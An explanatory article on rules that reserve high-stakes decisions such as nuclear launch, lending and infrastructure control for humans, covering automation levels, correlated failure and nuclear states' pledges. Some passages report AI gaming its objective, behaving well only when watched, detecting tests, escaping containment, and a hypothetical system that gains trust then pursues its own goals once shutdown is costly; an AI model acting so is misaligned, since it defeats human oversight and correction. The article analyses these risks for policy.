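# Prohibitions on Delegating High-Stakes Decisions to AI

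## What does it mean to forbid AI a decision rather than a capability?

Prohibitions on delegating high-stakes decisions to AI are rules that reserve certain decisions for humans, however well a machine might make them. Governments have written or proposed such rules for the use of nuclear weapons, credit, insurance, welfare benefits, the courts, and the control of power and water systems. Other AI rules apply to the technology itself, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a model or requiring tests before its release. A ban on delegation instead restricts which decisions people may hand over to it.

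Forbidding AI a decision restricts who may commit an institution to an answer, whatever the AI is capable of. For example, a bank may use a language model to read an applicant's payslips, estimate the chance of default and draft an assessment of the loan. Under a rule that reserves refusals for people, the model may not turn the applicant down, even if the bank has good evidence that the model judges applicants better than its loan officers do. The main doubt about such rules is whether anyone can enforce them when people hand authority to machines in small steps, each too minor to look like a breach.

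### Authority limits and capability limits

Delegated authority is the power people give a system to make or carry out a decision without a person deciding that case. An authority limit restricts what an AI system may decide or do, however capable it is, while a capability limit restricts how powerful a system developers may build or release. A reserved decision is one that a rule keeps for humans. Decision support is AI output that informs a decision formally left to a person.

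In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished the power to make a decision from the ability to make it. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. An authority limit withholds this kind of power from machines, whereas a capability limit withholds the ability. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) makes the same point about current systems: "a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make."

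Capability limits bind the developer, who trains the model, and they follow the model into every use. Authority limits mostly bind the deployer, such as a bank, hospital or ministry that uses the model, but some also bind the developer. As *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes it, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required builders of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a person could monitor them, reject their outputs and stop them. American medical law ties the developer's burden to the deployer's choice. Software that supports a health professional, who can review the basis of its recommendation, generally falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers avoid the Food and Drug Administration's costly approval process. The designer need only intend that a professional review the output. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, an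 alert system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, its team worked with officials to make sure that the software counted as decision support.

A developer that uses its own models at work is also a deployer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which decisions the leading AI companies will keep for humans as their AI agents improve. (An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) One of those companies, Anthropic, is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which ones.

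An authority limit applies regardless of capability, so it can cover a very simple machine. A spreadsheet that rejects every applicant below a fixed score exercises delegated authority just as a frontier model would. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "solely automated" decisions with significant effects on people, and it sets no minimum level of intelligence. But an authority limit also leaves a very powerful model free to exist and to do any job that no rule names, and it works only while the system keeps within its permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, so a written restriction is effective only where procedures and technical controls enforce it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, agents with strong hacking skills have already got round restrictions meant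 to contain them. For such systems, an authority limit depends on containment or on the system's own willingness to comply.

### The steps of a decision

"Making a decision" has a narrow sense and a broad one, as Moor noted. In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, like picking a card. In the broad sense, it also includes finding and weighing the options. Most cases can be described in five steps. For a loan, a system gathers information (payslips, credit history), analyses it to estimate the probability of default, recommends an answer, chooses the answer, and executes it by sending the letter and closing the file. Most limits on AI authority apply to the last two steps and leave the first three open to machines.

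Engineers had by then begun to grade how far a machine goes along this path. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in roughly this form:

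1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and must then inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
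10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The step from level five to level six matters most for the law. Level five puts a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve each action, so a loan refusal takes effect only if the loan officer approves it. At level six, the refusal takes effect unless the officer stops it. This is what people usually mean by a human on the loop, who watches and can step in.

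A single scale cannot show that one system can be highly automated at one step and barely automated at the next. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore applied the levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A bank might run the first two at level ten and the third at level four. Around the same time, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels in a control task. Designers had traditionally given each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine, and the intermediate levels were meant to keep the operator involved.

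The best-known later scale, the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, grades the ability of the car, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's scale grades the division of control. The levels run from a car in which a person performs every task to one that can drive itself in all conditions. Crootof and colleagues warn against reading them as a scale of human involvement, since a car at the top level may still carry a person with a legal incentive to take the wheel. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, also distinguishes delegated authority from autonomy, and treats authority as something an organisation can grant at different stages of a decision. Ordinary users seem to make a similar distinction. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI should do separately from where authority over consequential decisions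 should stay.

### Five forms of rule

Authority limits take five main forms, which differ in the step where they apply. Most of the examples below come from the law that Crootof and colleagues survey.

| Form of rule | Where it takes hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Every step that the rule names | The draft EU AI Act barred public authorities from using AI "social scores" to disadvantage people. |
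| Required human decision | Choice | Software may suggest a drug, but only certain licensed professionals may prescribe it. |
| Required human approval | Between choice and execution | Under the draft EU AI Act, nobody could act on certain biometric matches until two people had confirmed them. |
| Right to human review afterwards | After execution | Under the GDPR, a person who receives a permitted automated decision can demand human intervention and contest the result. |
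| Power to override or stop | During execution | Under the EU AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output or halt it. |

Requiring an officer to make a decision is different from requiring an officer to approve one, though the two look alike on an organisation chart. An officer who decides weighs the applicant, perhaps with a model's help, while an officer who approves releases an answer the model has already picked. Review afterwards places the burden on the person who lost, who has to know about the decision and object to it. It also comes too late for irreversible harm, which rules it out for a missile launch. The 2024 statement by the United States and China accordingly concerns human control over the decision itself to use nuclear weapons.

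Legislatures often leave the form of oversight vague. The legal scholar Ben Green has collected more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit algorithms from making decisions alone, others stress the official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight.

Several writers would match the form of the restriction to the stakes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes tiers in which a system may propose decisions under mandatory supervision, but serves only as a support tool in high-risk work such as surgery or the use of autonomous weapons. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) assigns different levels of authority to steps within a single task. Recommending a firewall change needs less authority than deploying it, and drafting a safety-critical update needs less than releasing it to patients. The paper would also reduce a system's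 permission when the evidence behind an action is weaker, and would require every chain of delegation between agents to end with a human who can follow it. Tying permission to evidence is more demanding than keeping a fixed list of decisions reserved for humans, because someone has to judge the evidence before knowing what the system may do.

### Who signs and whose judgment settles the outcome

The person who signs a decision has formal authority over it, but practical authority belongs to whoever's judgment settles the outcome. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made a similar distinction in 1997 between formal and "real" authority within firms, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI. On this account, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers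 keep the right to sign. For example, if a loan officer sees one risk score and one recommended answer, the system may in effect decide every refusal the officer signs.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Nominal review is human approval given without examining the case. European regulators addressed nominal review when they advised that human involvement under the GDPR must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Some scholars nonetheless read the GDPR's restriction on "solely" automated decisions literally, so that a company could escape it by adding any human at all. A Colorado law on facial recognition by government agencies tries to close that gap by defining meaningful review as review by people with training and the authority to alter the decision. *Human-controllable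 AI* adds that the system's design must let human corrections take effect, such as a physician's correction of an automated diagnosis.

Conversely, people outside the "loop" may hold the practical authority. A manager who sets the cut-off score for a fully automatic lender decides thousands of refusals without seeing one applicant. How a rule defines the loop therefore matters a great deal, as Crootof and colleagues show with the example of an elevator. No human is in the loop if the task is moving the car between floors, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

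The same ambiguity affects rules with far more at stake. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed defining autonomous weapons by their autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. That definition excludes systems that only recommend targets, even though their recommendations can lead to deaths. Crootof and colleagues see a similar weakness in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which applies to the final decision and may miss earlier automated steps that narrow the human's options.

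### Weizenbaum's argument

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic argument that some decisions should stay closed to computers, however capable they become. In 1966 he created ELIZA, an early chatbot, and was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In its central passage, reprinted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach correct ones. He argues that people still should not give them these tasks, because the machine would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept."

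Weizenbaum's argument was about authority. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accused Weizenbaum's book of claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a person, so its intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient whose therapist is a machine would come to see himself as a mere object.

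His case contains two claims that lead to different rules. The first is that the machine's grounds are unacceptable "always and necessarily", which would justify a permanent ban, whatever tests show. The second is that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." A ban based on the second claim should lapse once someone shows that a machine is wise.

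Moor opposed a permanent prohibition. An outsider may lack information about a community, he argued, but an informed outsider can still be competent, as a visiting physician may be. He thought evidence should settle how well a computer decides. People can check its record where answers are clearly right or wrong, and examine the reasons it gives where standards are fuzzy, as in a court. This answers Weizenbaum's objection about competence, but it does less to address his worry about how being judged by a machine affects people, such as patients.

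Moor also rejected three general rules that still appear in policy debates. The first reserves for humans every decision they want to make, which would lead to avoidable deaths if computers diagnosed disease far better than doctors. The second reserves for humans every decision they make more competently, which would force people into dangerous or deadening work for a small gain in quality. The third requires that humans always be able to override a computer. Moor imagined self-driving cars that greatly reduced road deaths, with accidents soaring whenever a person took over, and concluded that removing the override could then be right.

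He kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, because people judge every other decision by them. He admitted that this rules out very little. For everything else, he relied on people to keep asking how a computer had proved its competence and why it should decide in place of a human, and he feared that economic pressure would lead them to stop.

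## How could such a ban lower the risk of catastrophe, and what does it leave untouched?

Bans on delegating high-stakes decisions to AI could lower the risk of catastrophe because a bad choice does no harm until someone or something carries it out. A model that wrongly concludes that a dam should open its gates is harmless if it can only write a memo, but it could flood a valley if it controls the gates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argues that an AI system with goals its makers never intended need not be a problem as long as people have enough power to prevent its harmful actions, and that the possible damage depends on how much power the system holds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes catastrophe by a system acting on its own as the result of a combination of properties, including capability, autonomy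 and access to the outside world. Limiting a system's authority reduces its autonomy and access.

Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will make good choices. Designers struggle to specify exactly what they want, and a system may satisfy the specification without doing the job. The Center for AI Safety's survey describes a case in which researchers used a camera to judge whether a robot arm had grasped a ball, and the arm learned to place its hand between the ball and the lens. Tests may also miss such failures. Volkswagen's engine software lowered emissions only under laboratory conditions, and the survey warns that an AI might likewise behave well only while people are watching. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that behaviour undermining human control is now a major practical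 obstacle to safety testing. Some models can detect when they are being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes the oversight harder for people to check.

Even if people cannot ensure that an AI will choose well, they can withhold the power to act on its choices. That limits the damage from any one mistake and leaves time to correct it. The survey describes a hypothetical system that passes every safety test because it has learned to behave as its testers want. Users come to trust it, give it more power and supervise it less, and it starts pursuing its own goals only once shutting it down would cost too much. A ban on delegation would keep people from handing over that power, even if every test had missed the problem. Capability tests and alignment training offer no such protection against a flaw that nobody has found.

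A ban could also lower the risk of a slower catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how institutions could transfer authority over important decisions to AI until people lose meaningful influence and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not lead to this outcome, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Reserving some decisions for people helps preserve both, because it keeps people in their jobs who still know how to do the work.

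### Who argues for the ban, and on what grounds

In its survey, the Center for AI Safety proposes keeping AI out of high-risk settings "until safety has been conclusively demonstrated" and barring it from places where shutting it down would be extremely costly, such as critical infrastructure. The Center also calls on nuclear-armed countries to make clear that a human must always decide to launch. Most of these proposals resemble Weizenbaum's narrower claim, which supports only a temporary ban.

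Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that certain decisions must never be delegated, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to the Vatican's academy on the ethics of life. His grounds were mainly moral. He warned that a person whom the authorities put on a list of suspects or in a border-control database risks becoming a mere piece of data. But he also valued predictability, calling a reliable system that serves people more precious than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.

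Pope Leo's wording is less strict than the headline claim. Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", according to the English version quoted in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). A human on the loop might satisfy that wording, even though the system makes the choice. The pope was more specific about weapons, urging the states due to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. In August, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

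The moral argument for a ban would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. The safety argument is incomplete without a reason why a ban would still lower risk in that case, because the machine seems at first to be the safer choice.

### A thousand sites and one model

Suppose 1,000 pumping stations each have their own operator, and each operator independently makes a disastrous mistake in 1% of years. The country then loses about ten stations in an average year, and usually between 4 and 16. The chance of losing 100 or more in the same year is below 1 in 10<sup>62</sup>.

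Now suppose that one shared model runs every station and fails in only 0.1% of years. The average loss falls tenfold, to one station a year. But the country loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and all 1,000 stations in the remaining one. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one total loss is about 5%.

In a third arrangement, the model advises and the operators decide. Suppose each operator independently catches 90% of the model's disastrous recommendations and makes no other mistakes.

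| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Typical year | Worst year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate operators | 10 stations | 4 to 16 | about 20 |
| One shared model, no operators | 1 station | 0 | 1,000 |
| Shared model, operators decide | 0.1 stations | 0 | about 100 |

A ban on delegation is meant to reduce the risk of losing all the stations at once, but it works only as well as the operators check the model's recommendations. If they approve everything, the third arrangement becomes the same as the second, with the added cost of the operators' wages. Real operators would also sometimes override good advice, which would raise the average loss.

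The shared model is a worse choice than separate operators only if losing all 1,000 stations at once is more than ten times as bad as losing them one at a time. That is plausible for water or power, where neighbours can help if a few sites fail but not if all of them do. If society could never recover, a total loss may be far more than ten times as bad.

The example assumes that failures are either wholly separate or wholly shared, and most real cases lie in between. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the middle ground. If N agents each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average error is

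(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the risk cannot fall below a fixed minimum. The formula applies to people too. If the pumping-station operators' failures had a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because they all trained from one faulty manual, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would rise from about 3 stations to about 32, the same as for the shared model. Human control therefore protects against mass failure only to the extent that the humans judge independently.

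### Do AI systems really fail together?

Ross and colleagues tested whether language models behave independently by giving seven of them the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's behaviour explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, which suggests that buying from several companies may not make the models' decisions independent. Combining even an unlimited number of such models could reduce the variance of this remaining behaviour only to about half that of a single model.

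In simulated markets, adding language-model traders brought prices closer to true value, so correlated behaviour was not always harmful. The effect reversed when every model received the same false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors then reached five to seven times the baseline when language models did all the trading except the market maker's. The simulations covered a single asset, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

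The worry about shared systems predates language models. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question parts of this worry. They agree that many different algorithms carry more information than one algorithm of the same quality, but a single "ensemble" that combines them all can do at least as well, and often better. This is a good answer to concerns about the quality of decisions but a weaker one to concerns about simultaneous breakdown, since a faulty update to the ensemble could still stop every site that uses it.

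The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. Robotaxis illustrate this on a small scale. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), citing Wuhan's traffic police, reports that more than 100 driverless cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the city at about the same time on 31 March 2026, leaving some passengers inside for up to 90 minutes. A hundred human taxi drivers would be very unlikely to all stop at once. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a June recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Shared software also means that one repair can correct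 every copy, which helps greatly after a traffic jam but not after a catastrophe that leaves no one to make the repair.

### Human error, delay and competition

The most familiar objection is that people make mistakes too, and sometimes more of them. The legal scholar Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes the choice as "digital algorithms versus human algorithms". People tire, forget, age and act on impulse. They give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and they look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Groups of officials have further problems, and outsiders often cannot tell how they reached a decision. Coglianese concludes that machine learning may improve on human decisions in accuracy, speed, capacity and consistency, and finds nothing in current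 American legal doctrine that would categorically rule it out.

However, a lower error rate can come with a worse pattern of errors, as the pumping stations show. This argument is strong for launching missiles or running a national grid, but much weaker for a single loan or benefit claim, where one mistake seldom sets off another. Unless the same fault affects thousands of applicants at once, a ban in those fields has to rest on fairness, dignity or accountability, because Coglianese may well be right about safety.

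His own conditions for using machine learning, which include a well-defined objective and repeated tasks, also limit the objection. Approving benefit claims can meet them, but deciding to launch nuclear weapons cannot, since nobody has a record of past nuclear wars on which to train or test a system. Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false, although protocol required him to treat it as genuine. His decision shows the value of a second judgment when an alarm is wrong, but it does not establish that people are more reliable in general, because another officer in his place might have followed the protocol.

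Delay is a more direct drawback. A person takes longer than a machine, and waiting can lead to deaths in an emergency or financial losses in a market. In the pumping-station example, refusing the model altogether means losing nine extra stations in an average year. The country accepts those losses to guard against losing everything, but the people who bear them may not be the people who are protected. The best response is to keep the list of reserved decisions short and limit it to those where a wrong answer is irreversible and an hour's wait does little harm. The decision about how to respond to a possible nuclear attack fits this badly, because it is both irreversible and urgent. Even there, delay is valuable if the alarm is false, because it gives someone time to discover the error.

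Rivals who delegate may gain an advantage over those who do not. The Center for AI Safety's survey explains why this pressure is hard to resist. A military leader might see a 10% chance of losing control of automated weapons, but a 99% chance of losing a war without them. That leader could rationally accept a risk of extinction, and so could the leader on the other side. Companies face a milder form of this pressure, as cautious firms lose customers to reckless ones.

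Common rules are the usual answer, since a limit that binds every competitor removes most of the advantage of breaking it. A regulator can impose such a limit on companies in one country, but a limit on states depends on agreement and some way to check compliance. A state may also gain from restraint even if others do not follow. The survey warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides answer each other's attacks too quickly for people to step in, much as trading algorithms amplified one another in the stock market crash of May 2010. This escalation requires automatic retaliation on both sides, so a human decision on either side can break it. But one side's restraint would not stop the other side's system from launching a mistaken first attack.

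### Systems that get round the ban, and people who need no AI to decide

According to the survey, the control people hand over at the start may not determine how much an AI ends up with, since a capable system could acquire more by legitimate means, deception or force. An AI could also influence decisions reserved for people. For example, an assistant that knows an official's habits and has earned the official's trust might steer the official's choice. A ban on delegation offers little direct protection against such influence, because the official still formally makes the decision.

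Supporters of the ban can fairly answer that it was meant to work alongside other controls. Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing AI agents, which include giving each agent only the access it needs, keeping it interruptible and making its actions traceable. A limit on authority gives those controls a clear standard. If only people may open a certain valve, for example, an alarm can detect an agent opening it. But the argument for withholding power fails if a system can defeat the controls too, and then only a limit on capability or real progress in alignment would help.

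The largest gap in such a ban is misuse by people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. An extremist group that uses a model to design a virus makes every important decision itself, so it complies with a rule that humans must decide. For this danger, the Center for AI Safety instead proposes restricting access to dangerous capabilities, scrutinizing biological models more closely, and making developers legally liable. A ban also would not stop someone who deliberately releases a destructive agent, since that person does not intend to obey it.

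A ban offers some protection against misuse by governments. The survey warns that AI could let a small group control a population without the millions of willing officials that a regime has needed until now. If only people may legally decide to arrest, detain or use force, a regime still needs many officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. A determined dictator could repeal the law, but would have to do so openly before replacing the officials with AI.

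### Starting and stopping

Much of the ban's value depends on whether it forbids machines to start dangerous processes or to stop them. Requiring a person to approve the start gives them a chance to catch an error before it causes harm. Requiring approval for a shutdown removes a safeguard, and may leave a reactor running while someone looks for a supervisor. Engineers have long relied on automatic safety shutdowns for this reason, and a ban that included them could increase the risk of catastrophe.

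The difference lies in what happens after a mistake. If a system wrongly halts a pump, people can usually inspect it and start it again, but nobody can call back a missile fired by mistake. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing a cyber-defence system called MonsterMind to detect and block attacks on American infrastructure automatically. A suggested later version would have struck back without any human involvement. A mistaken block cuts off some legitimate traffic for a while, whereas a mistaken counterattack may hit an innocent country, which may have an automatic response of its own.

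Stopping is not always safe, though. The passengers in Wuhan were stranded in heavy traffic because their cars had stopped. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars that had run out of charge blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. Stopping can also mean cutting the power to a hospital or closing the valve that supplies a city's water. The useful test is therefore which mistake people could recover from, whether or not the machine was switching something off. In lending, a refusal hurts the applicant, so a rule may require a person to make any refusal while letting software approve loans.

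A shutdown that is safe at one site can also be dangerous when repeated across many. If one shared model is allowed to shut down any of the 1,000 pumping stations, a single false alarm could leave the whole country without water. A rule could let the model stop one station immediately without approval, but require a person's approval before it stops a hundred.

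## What have nuclear states promised about AI and launch decisions?

The best-known limit on AI's authority is a sentence in the White House summary of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the summary, both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, without saying what that would require.

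Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the sentence was the first such statement by the two countries, according to a White House transcript. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that, over the longer term, two nuclear powers with strong AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He said of the joint principle that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there." A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a similar commitment at a summit in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain the change, and said only that the two countries had lacked this agreement a year earlier and had it now. He had no assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office two months later, would keep to it.

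The Lima sentence defines neither "human control" nor "the decision to use", so it is unclear whether a president who takes under a minute to approve whatever a system recommends would count as controlling the decision. Neither government offered the other a way to check its command systems. A readout has no legal force, so either president could drop the commitment without breaking a treaty. Russia was not a party to the commitment, although it has more than 5,000 warheads and China has about 600, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

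### What the other nuclear states have said

The United States had already promised more than this in August 2022, in a joint paper with Britain and France for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three governments committed to keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Association, an American research and advocacy group, last reviewed its list of pledges in July 2026.

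Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the Lima statement as an echo of the 2022 paper. The statement repeats the principle but drops the word "informing", so it covers only the final choice, while the 2022 wording also covers the people who judge whether a warning is real and who prepare the president's options.

In a defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which openly allows for AI in those systems. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to stay under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. A machine that fired without orders would clearly violate that principle, but it is much less clear that one that persuaded its commanders to fire would do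 so.

In December 2024, Russia told the UN that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint", but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. The objection is fair, though Russia's own promise is also unclear. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, but did not specify where in the process. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges the other nuclear states to endorse it. The Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

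*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) found that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT all accept the idea of a human in the loop, but that it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap. All five also see value in AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likewise found little clarity about national positions or about what human control means.

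In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted no, although both say that humans will control their nuclear weapons. These positions are compatible because the resolution covered all of NC3, and a government can reserve the launch decision for a person while still wanting AI in the rest of the system.

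### American law

The United States has gone furthest in putting the principle into legislation, though its first attempt was mild. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2025, states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the integrity of three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive human action is something a person must do, such as turning a launch key, so that a launch cannot happen through inaction.

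The word "execution" means the clause protects the steps that follow the president's decision. In the same section, Congress praises AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, and AI used in either area could shape the decision itself. Congress attached no penalty, test or reporting duty, so the section directs officials but gives no one a means to enforce it.

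The Senate Armed Services Committee included a stricter clause in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 act, which it finished in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would categorically prohibit the use of autonomous systems and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted the new text, most of which came from a Democratic bill.

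The committee did not extend the ban to nuclear targeting, the choice of what to strike and with which weapon. Eight days earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed covering it in a separate bill. Liang describes her proposal as a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a less absolute rule, under which AI may support targeting but a designated person must decide, with documented authority and a practical ability to override or stop the system. On that reading, targeting would become a reserved decision. Either version would cover an earlier stage of the process than the committee's clause does.

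The House version of the defence act, which its committee approved on 5 June, told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous systems but left more to the department's discretion than the Senate version did. When Liang wrote that summer, the Senate framework, including its ban on AI launch decisions, was still a committee recommendation, and it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass it.

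The executive branch can change the wording of its promise without Congress. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing" those decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the new wording keeps the important word "informing". But it drops "all actions critical to", so a government could claim to meet it with one person somewhere in the chain.

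| Commitment | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | No | Assumed | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes, extent unclear | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal year 2027 | No | Yes | Not stated |

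### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi returned to the subject at the White House in September 2026, and their governments published different accounts. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both. The Chinese readout said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that "AI must be kept under human control." The American fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

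China publicised a principle, while the United States publicised a procedure, which Lonergan argues is not arms control because it has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either side's AI. She compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps in which rivals share information to make accidental escalation less likely. By that standard, a hotline can be useful even if neither country changes its command systems.

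It is harder to establish what the US and China agreed in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

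Chinese state media gave a different emphasis. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The leaders plainly discussed AI, but neither account describes a separate session of the Dialogue, so it remains unclear whether their officials held the promised exchange.

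Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all major military action. It is also looser, because people can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and his phrasing describes the machine as making the decision while people take part. An officer on the loop who monitors a system and has a few seconds to stop it would be involved.

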